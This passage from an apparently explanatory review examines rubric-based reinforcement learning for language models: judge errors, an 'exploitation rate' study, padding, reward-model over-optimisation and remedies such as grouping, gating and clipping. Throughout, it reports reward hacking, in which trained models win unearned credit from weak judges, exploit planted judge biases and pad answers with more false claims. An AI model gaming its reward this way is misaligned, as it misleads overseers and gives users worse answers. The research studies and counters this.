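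| Criteria written for each prompt | 13.52% | 10.52% |
| Separate scores, criteria introduced one at a time | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Separate choices, criteria introduced one at a time | 14.60% | 25.38% |

Here, moving from scores to choices between responses added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a medical criterion fairly consistently, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, but needs a second story for comparison to judge whether a plot is clear.

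Motwani and colleagues found that a weighted sum of separate scores did much better than one score for the whole rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite when they compared explicit and implicit aggregation. The experiments are not equivalent, because Motwani and colleagues also introduced the criteria gradually and gave the newest criterion half the weight. Even so, developers can't assume that training on one rating informed by the rubric will always produce a better model than training on a sum of separate verdicts.

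The general criteria also did well, although Gunjal and colleagues had found generic criteria inadequate. Gunjal and colleagues used only four criteria, whereas Motwani and colleagues used 13, drawn partly from HealthBench's rubrics. A fixed list may therefore be enough if it is detailed and suits the subject, but criteria drawn from HealthBench's rubrics would be expected to do well on HealthBench.

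## When the rubric score rises and overall quality falls

Much of the evidence for rubric training comes from tests that also score responses against criteria. A model could do better on such tests while its responses got worse in ways no criterion covered. At Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three of the six researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

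The rubric score can rise while overall quality falls for two reasons. The judge may credit criteria that the response does not meet, or may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out much of what makes a response good.

### Two training judges and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, the same model and algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used. The medical and science prompts came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics that language models wrote. Its medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria. For every response, a judge read the whole rubric and answered yes or no to each criterion.

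Each subject had two training runs, one with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results. The panel took no part in training, so the trained model could not learn the panel's weaknesses directly.

Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority on 1,000 prompts in each subject. The table gives percentages of all verdicts:

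| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrong yes | Wrong no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

A wrong yes is the more dangerous mistake in training, because it rewards the model for something it did not do.

The researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 yes-or-no verdicts in each subject. The weak judge's macro-F1 was 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science. The strong judge and the three panel members all scored between 0.794 and 0.813. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel's main advantage is that it played no part in training.

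### Credit for criteria that the response does not meet

To track the first failure, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. At intervals during training, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / all newly credited criteria

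With the weak judge in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that had not been earned rose from 39 to 65 per cent. This rate covers only new credits, so it does not mean that 65 per cent of the model's total reward was false. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, notes that the strong judge showed no such trend.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge doesn't make more mistakes. Suppose the weak judge wrongly credits 60 new criteria in every stretch of training. If the number of genuine new successes falls from 94 to 32, the rate rises from 39 to 65 per cent.

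The model's medical reward, as judged by the panel, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 training steps, then levelled off and ended at 0.36. The weak judge's scores peaked much later, so a developer who watched only those scores would have trained for too long.

Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, were similar. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and ended at 0.277, still better than no training. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

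The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not confined to the smallest model. In other experiments, researchers planted biases in judges. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

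Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the stall without an outside judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much the model's probability for those responses fell when the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write that way without the rubric. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the difference was smallest exactly when the panel's scores peaked, and for the 32-billion-parameter model it was smallest 75 steps before the peak.

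The same test showed how much the model could gain from seeing the rubric. Before any training, the panel gave it 0.75 on medical prompts when it had the rubric, about twice the best score it reached through training without the rubric. Many criteria state the facts that a response should contain, so the model could repeat them.

### Three recurring errors

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each unearned credit, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. Three errors recurred: the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, treated implied content as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one.

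One of the medical criteria can illustrate all three. It requires the response to state that blood plasma increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The responses below are invented, and a judge that accepts any of them makes a mistake:

| Error | Response | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | Plasma increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. | The dilution of the blood |
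| Implied content | Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, even though the body makes more red cells. | The explanation, which the judge has to infer |
| Related claim | Total blood volume rises during pregnancy. | Any comparison of plasma with red cells |

The grading instructions required every judge to answer yes only if the response met all parts of a criterion, so the first error breaks an explicit rule. Splitting compound criteria into single claims would make this error less likely. The other two errors can occur even with the simplest criterion.

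### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A strong judge reduces these errors, but the trained model's responses still got worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final version of the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric.

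For the rubric-free judgements, each panel member rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall rating. It did this twice, with the responses in each order. The table gives the average ratings, along with the changes on HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
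| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the first set of prompts, the only quality that improved was completeness, which is closest to what the rubrics reward. Conciseness fell the most, as the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. All three panel members lowered their overall ratings, by 0.74 to 1.39 points.

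The panel's verdicts with and without the rubric were also almost unrelated on individual prompts. A majority named a winner under both methods on 432 prompts, and the winner was the same on 27.8 per cent of them. Chance alone would produce 26.6 per cent agreement, given how often each method favoured each model, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.02.

The untrained model was ahead of the trained one in all four training runs, and by more when the judge used in training was weak. In a comparison that appears to use GPT-5.4's ratings alone, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons.

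The reversal was milder on HealthBench. Among 718 prompts with clear winners, rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent, and kappa between the two kinds of verdict was about 0.21. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder pattern to HealthBench's criteria, which give more weight to faults. That weighting could help explain the better agreement, but not the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings, because those judges never saw the criteria and the model had not trained on them. A more likely reason for the smaller drop is that responses to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the other prompts.

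### Rewarding what is present

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of criteria the rubrics use. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria penalise faults, such as a false statement or invented eligibility rules.

The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 per cent, while the rest fitted neither group. The last two columns show the percentage of criteria, adjusted for weight, that the responses met before and after training:

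| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Has a certain style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
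| Avoids specified content | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

The model improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can often satisfy by adding the same advice to see a doctor. Specific facts carry about half the weight, but the model improved on them by only about 12.5 points.

With these weights, faults lowered the model's score very little. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the average score, and the loss on absence-based criteria took away about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, a third of what it gained.

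Faults are harder to list than requirements. The writer of a rubric for a question about anaemia in pregnancy can name the facts a good answer should include, but cannot list every way an answer could go wrong, such as by rambling, overstating its certainty or making a subtly false claim. A criterion that penalises one mistake helps only if a response makes that mistake. Penalising all false statements covers more, but the judge then has to check every claim.

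The checklist for the station poems has the same gap, since it can include an item for a waiting figure but not one for every way a poem can be dull. Clinical checklists also tended to reward thoroughness.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the usual rubric reward as recall without precision. This reward measures how much of the wanted content appears in the response, but not how much of the response is necessary and correct.

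### Longer responses and more false claims

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked responses to the same prompts across eight stages of training to see whether presence-based criteria and padding are associated. Hard prompts tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which can hide the effect of training, so the researchers compared each response with the average for its own prompt.

Responses that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their prompt tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Performance on absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

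However, the correlation between presence-based performance and the share of claims that were false was only −0.01. The model may have been wrong about as often per claim as before but made more claims. That alone could lower its rating for factual correctness, because the judges' scale counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If 10 per cent of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims gets a 5 and one with 40 gets a 3. Four false claims may still be worse for a patient than two, but the model might need to give shorter answers rather than learn more medicine.

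These results are correlational. Length, the number of claims and rubric scores all rose during training, and anything else that training steadily changed would correlate with them too. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established a cause, and they propose changing the weights as a next step.

Ryu and colleagues tried giving absence-based criteria more weight, using the same untrained model, source of prompts and instructions for the rubric-free judge. Their model won only 3.1 per cent of medical comparisons with its untrained version after training on the standard rubric reward, and 8.5 per cent after training with the extra weight. The imbalance in weights therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem, although extra weight cannot make up for criteria that nobody wrote. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultations but attributes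 it to adding up separate verdicts.

### How far the finding reaches

No physician compared the trained and untrained responses. The comparison with human experts covered only yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, and a model that is good at those may still judge whole answers poorly.

These judges preferred the shorter responses, even though language-model judges often favour longer text. Their instructions encouraged this by requiring them to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The judges did not see the rubric for the prompt, but they did have general criteria. A patient who wanted every option explained might have preferred some of the longer responses.

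Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main setting only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The later studies make chance an unlikely explanation for the result in medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two rubric-free judges preferred the untrained medical model on average over three runs. However, they disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained models in dialogue and writing. We therefore can't assume that the medical result applies to poems.

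Unearned credits also rose with the larger models, but the published comparison of rubric-based and rubric-free verdicts covers only a small model, with seven billion parameters. A more capable model might fill a longer answer with accurate and useful material.

The study does not show that yes-or-no answers were the cause either. The same three models judged the same responses, but the rubric changed the unit of judgement, the scale, how scores were combined and the information the models had. Grading the same criteria from 0 to 4 could also encourage padding if most of them still rewarded added content.

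### Over-optimising a holistic reward

Holistic rewards can fail in a similar way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before rubric rewards became common. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses.

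The researchers then selected responses that a smaller reward model scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, and tracked how the large model scored them. The large model's score rose at first, but fell under stronger optimisation while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, in which pursuing an imperfect score eventually harms the quality it is meant to measure.

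In one method, the smaller reward model picked the best of several responses. The large model's score then followed

score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the score starts at 0, peaks at 1 when d is 2, and returns to 0 when d is 4. Reaching a d of 2 requires choosing among about 150 responses. For reinforcement learning, the second d in the formula becomes log d.

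More labelled pairs and larger reward models led to better scores from the large model. Training a larger chatbot did not make over-optimisation noticeably worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard.

Switching from a rubric to an overall verdict therefore doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking. In all these experiments the standard of quality was a model, and a model can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* describes training a model against judges that reason before deciding. The resulting text fooled even the stronger judge that served as the standard, and won 89.6 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on a later version of Arena Hard.

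## Ways of combining criteria with an overall judgement

Even if models can exploit both written criteria and overall verdicts, a developer might still do better by combining verdicts differently or using both kinds together. Several groups tried this in 2026. Most kept the criteria but changed how they scored or added up the answers, and some added a judgement of the whole response.

### How minor items can outweigh a critical one

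Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. A doctor should see a baby that young urgently. The table shows an invented rubric with two answers, a short one that gives this advice and a long one that leaves it out:

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Tells the parent to have the baby seen at once | 3 | Yes | No |
| | Explains why fever is serious at this age | 1 | Yes | Yes |
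| | Lists warning signs | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Care until then | Explains how to take the temperature | 1 | No | Yes |
| | Recommends regular feeding | 1 | No | Yes |
| | Recommends light clothing | 1 | No | Yes |
| | Warns against giving medicine without advice | 1 | No | Yes |

With a weighted sum, the short answer gets 5/9 (0.56) and the long answer gets 6/9 (0.67). The long answer scores higher because its four minor items together outweigh the urgent advice it omits. A weight of 5 on the urgent advice would put the short answer ahead, but a rubric with more minor items could reverse the order again.

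*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this effect compensation. Training is likely to teach a model to exploit it, because general reminders are easier to produce than a sound clinical decision and can add as much to the score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with a weighted sum, then tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on the physicians' general criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both. Average coverage over three training runs rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

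One trained model, given only the words "My baby has a fever", wrote about 10,900 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine these follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

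reward = total weight of the groups fully met / total weight of all groups

In the fever example, the short answer still gets 5/9 (0.56), but the long one now gets 4/9 (0.44).

Grouping also changes how much a single item adds to the model's score. Suppose the model gives the urgent advice in 10% of its answers, and the explanation and the warning signs in 90% each, all independently. With a weighted sum, including the warning signs always adds 1/9, or 0.11. With grouping, including them adds an average of 5/9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.05, because the rest of the group is usually incomplete. Including the urgent advice adds 0.33 with a weighted sum and an average of 0.45 with grouping.

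In the full method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per group. The researchers compared this method with several alternatives:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
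| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, yes or no | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, graded from 0 to 3 | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the aggregation rule matters. Implicit aggregation, which uses one overall rating, did as well as the full method without any grouping. But every version still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

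The last two rows are an unusually well-controlled test of the response scale because both use the same rewritten groups. Results with yes-or-no verdicts and with four grades differed by half a point, less than the variation between training runs.

Grouping may not work quite as the fever example suggests. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the rewards changed. On a 100-point scale, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points and the grouped reward by 0.8. It lowered the full method's reward by only 2.2 points, and a simple paraphrase could move any of these rewards by about one. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from removing the reward for padding, not from a larger penalty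 for missing the critical advice. Many of the original answers may have already failed the relevant group, in which case deleting the recommendation could barely lower their reward.

Length is also harder to rule out than the researchers suggest. Halving the length limit cut the average response from 11,700 to 6,800 characters and barely changed appropriateness. But 6,800 is still more than twice the untrained model's average of 3,000, so much shorter answers might have done better.

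The researchers tried a simpler use of rubrics, training the model to imitate responses from RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score of six. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, the best score, and gave a HealthBench score about level with ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). The quality of the examples may explain much of these results. But accuracy on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond fell from 41.1 to 36.0 per cent, whereas ProRubric raised it to 43.9.

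Two language models judging without a rubric gave the remedy partial support, but no clinicians compared the answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in 67 per cent, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 per cent. When the weighted sum was compared with the untrained model, they chose the untrained model's answer in 66 and 94 per cent, respectively. ProRubric therefore did better than the weighted sum with both judges, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured it over the untrained model.

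How well the remedy worked also depended on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost, while the full method recovered 7.5. In writing, no points had been lost. On four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition, the weighted sum raised the score by 16.0 points and ProRubric raised it by 24.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored those criteria, so the gains don't show that readers would prefer the texts.

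### Gating on essential criteria

Grouping still lets one complete group make up for another that fails. A developer can prevent this with a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion. In the fever example, the long answer would get 0 and the short one would still get 0.56.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model on questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems. Each criterion receives a score from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria receive only partial credit. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of the scores.

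Across 15 benchmarks, the trained models scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Yu and colleagues also added criteria for intermediate steps and changed how they scored them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate. Most of the benchmark questions have known answers, so the results provide little evidence about open-ended work.

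If every response in a group fails an essential criterion, a gate gives them all zero reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Gates also make rubric mistakes more harmful, since wrongly marking one criterion as essential can reduce an excellent response's reward to zero.

### Yes-or-no verdicts, probabilities and graded scores

A language-model judge can provide more than a yes or no, because it assigns a probability to each answer. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, start from the log-odds:

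score = log(probability of yes) − log(probability of no)

A score of 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and higher scores mean a more confident "yes". A developer can turn the score into a yes-or-no verdict, convert it to a probability or leave it as it is.

Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties. With five equally weighted criteria, a response can have only six totals. Probabilities avoid exact ties but become almost indistinguishable near 0 and 1. For example, log-odds of 8 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999. Raw scores keep such differences, but one extreme score can outweigh several others.

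An invented example shows the problem with raw scores, along with the remedy that Fan and colleagues propose. Response A meets two criteria and response B meets one:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Raw average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Response B | −2 | −3 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

B has the higher raw average only because the judge is extremely confident about the third criterion. The remedy is to limit, or clip, extreme scores:

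1. Sort all the scores for all the responses to a prompt.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median.
3. Use the two medians as limits, and replace any score outside them with the nearer limit.
4. Average the resulting scores for each response.

Here the limits are −3 and 5, so the 15 becomes a 5 and A comes out ahead. Scores between the limits keep their differences.

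Equal weights do not give criteria equal influence, because a judge's scores separate responses more widely on some criteria than on others. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap between the average scores of responses that met a criterion and those that did not had a mean of about 22 across criteria and a standard deviation of about 9. When Fan and colleagues used the correct answers to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, the share of prompts on which the judge ranked every response correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. One reason is that stretching a small gap also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores.

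They compared the alternatives on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct verdict for every criterion. The table gives the percentage of prompts with the whole order right, and a measure of how often the top-scoring response was truly one of the best:

| Item scores | Mistral-7B, whole order | Qwen3.6-27B, whole order | Qwen3.6-27B, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 62.8 | 95.0 |
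| Probability | 74.6 | 85.1 | 96.6 |
| Raw log-odds | 75.3 | 84.9 | 96.2 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2 | 85.4 | 97.4 |

Yes-or-no verdicts do badly at getting the whole order right, partly because any tie between responses that should have different ranks counts as a failure. They are only 1 to 2 points behind in the last column, which gives partial credit for ties. Clipping is not always best. On the test portion of the dataset, Qwen3.6-27B ranked 81.0 per cent of prompts correctly with clipping and 81.6 per cent with raw scores.

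The study treats the ranking of responses by number of criteria met as the correct one. Its results therefore show how well each method reproduces this ranking, not how well it identifies the better response. Log-odds also measure the judge's confidence that a criterion is met, not how good the work is. A poem of exactly twelve lines should get a high score for a twelve-line limit, even though it only just meets it, because there is no doubt that it does. An expert's grade for imagery instead rates how good the imagery is.

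Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each. Its score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping. The three runs behind each average differed little, so the gain from clipping is probably real by that measure, although a language model scored the texts against criteria. The experiment supports clipping over raw scores, but it doesn't show that richer item scores produce better writing than yes-or-no answers, because the researchers did not train a version on yes-or-no verdicts.

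### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Examiners have long known that some questions are harder than others and that some separate strong candidates from weak ones better. Item response theory is a statistical model of both properties. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied it to rubrics. If z is the quality of a response, the probability that it meets a criterion is

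P(yes) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates better from worse responses, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network estimates a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's yes-or-no verdicts, given a prior that most responses are near average.

This can give different rewards to responses that meet the same number of criteria. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a is 1 for all of them. With a standard normal prior, a response that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34 and one that fails only the easiest gets about 0.25, although a simple count would give both 2 out of 3.

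In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, the method reduced the number of tied pairs by 2 to 58 per cent. Compared with the ordinary weighted sum, it raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points with one base model, but changed it by only −0.2 and 0.1 points with two others. Each result comes from a single training run. The 1.7-point gain in criteria met does not establish that the answers were better overall.

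The model also assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each criterion, which is doubtful when a rubric rewards both completeness and brevity. The clearer benefit is fewer requests to the judge. Using only the half of the criteria that should be most informative about the current responses cut requests by nearly half and gave about the same score as the ordinary method with all the criteria.

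### Balancing qualities and dropping criteria

A criterion for brevity may have little effect on length if dozens of other criteria in the rubric reward content. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, looked for this imbalance in rubrics for general chat. They had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria by which of five qualities they measured, including factual reliability and communication style. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stalled and the score for conciseness fell steadily. The Scale AI study had found a similar loss of conciseness with judges that did not use a rubric.

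Xia and colleagues tried to give each quality equal influence. The model writes eight responses to every prompt, and the researchers standardise the responses' scores on each quality separately, as GRPO does with the total reward. They then average the standardised scores, so a quality with two criteria counts as much as one with ten. On Arena Hard, whose judge is not given the training rubric, this method averaged 72.5 over the last third of training, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary weighted sum. The untrained model scored 61.8. Weighting the qualities equally without standardising them scored 64.8, lower than the weighted sum, because qualities with widely spread scores dominated.

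Rubric Dropout, a simpler method that other researchers proposed in 2026, leaves out a random share of the criteria each time it calculates the reward, so the model can't depend on satisfying any particular one. Xia and colleagues tested it and got Arena Hard scores of 68.7 with 30 per cent of the criteria dropped and 69.5 with 50 per cent. On HealthBench, balancing scored 55.7 and dropout 55.5, compared with 53.8 for the weighted sum. Xia and colleagues suggest that balancing helped less there because the medical rubrics were already more balanced.

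### Adding an overall judgement

Neither balancing nor dropout can reward a quality that the rubric omits, but an overall score could. The three station poems had checklist rewards of 1, 1 and 0.82, and the editor rated them 4, 8 and 9 out of 10. If the developer gives the checklist and the editor's rating equal weight, the combined rewards are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.86. This breaks the tie between the first two poems and puts the fourteen-line poem second. It comes first if the editor's rating has more than about 64 per cent of the weight. The developer therefore still has to decide how much craft can compensate for a broken requirement.

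The simplest addition to a checklist is a single yes-or-no item about the whole response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one that asked whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. This item carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Viswanathan and colleagues had added a similar item to their checklists.

Adding this item raised appropriateness after training on a weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping alone did. Appropriateness rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with one overall rating. Coverage did not fall with the weighted sum or ProRubric. Some improvement was likely, because the new item resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test. The benefit was also smaller when measured with GPT-5.6-luna, where the weighted sum rose from 14.4 to 18.0, compared with 22.4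 for grouping.

Adding one missing criterion recovered part of the loss even though the researchers kept the weighted sum. This complicates the claim that aggregation is the main problem and supports the Scale AI explanation that the rubrics were incomplete. Both explanations can be right, since minor items can compensate for a critical one only if they outweigh it, and a rubric without an item for relevance does not penalize padding.

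The overall item mainly discouraged padding. Adding rubric terms to the untrained model's answers raised the share of failing answers from 54.0 to 81.7 per cent, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 per cent. The item was also unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the original answers and judged 52 per cent of them unjustified. Even an unreliable overall item can apparently help when nothing else in the rubric penalises irrelevant material.

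Xia and colleagues combined a rubric reward with a graded overall score from a Skywork reward model trained on preferences. Adding the two directly may count some qualities twice, because the preference model also rewards much of what the rubric covers. They therefore kept only the part of the preference score that the rubric scores did not predict.

Suppose a rubric measures one quality, and its standardised score r has a correlation of 0.6 with the standardised preference score p. The remaining part of the preference score is

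remainder = (p − 0.6 × r) / 0.8

Dividing by 0.8 restores a standard deviation of 1. A response with r = 1 and p = 0.2 has a remainder of −0.5, and the average of r and the remainder is 0.25. A second response with r = 0 and p = 0.8 has a remainder of 1 and an average of 0.5. Averaging r and p directly would give 0.6 and 0.4, so removing the overlap reverses the order. The second response now ranks first because the preference model scores it highly for something the rubric does not measure.

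The table gives the average Arena Hard scores over the last third of training:

| Training reward | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Rubric, weighted sum | 67.4 |
| Rubric, balanced qualities | 72.5 |
| Preference score only | 77.1 |
| Weighted sum plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Balanced qualities plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Balanced qualities plus preference score, overlap removed | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the overall score. Removing it from the simple combination of both rewards lowered the result by 10.7 points, while removing the rubric lowered it by 1.0. Removing the overlap between the two added another 1.5 points. This also removed overlap among the rubric's own qualities, so the gain may not have come entirely from recovering what the rubric omitted.

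Arena Hard favours the preference score in much the same way as HealthBench favours rubrics, because both the reward and the test reflect overall preferences in chat. Xia and colleagues did not test the combination in medicine or science, where they lacked a suitable preference model. The part of the preference score that the rubric does not predict may contain the preference model's biases as well as qualities the rubric misses. If the model favours long answers for their own sake, taking out the overlap with the rubric scores would remove only the part of that bias that those scores predict.
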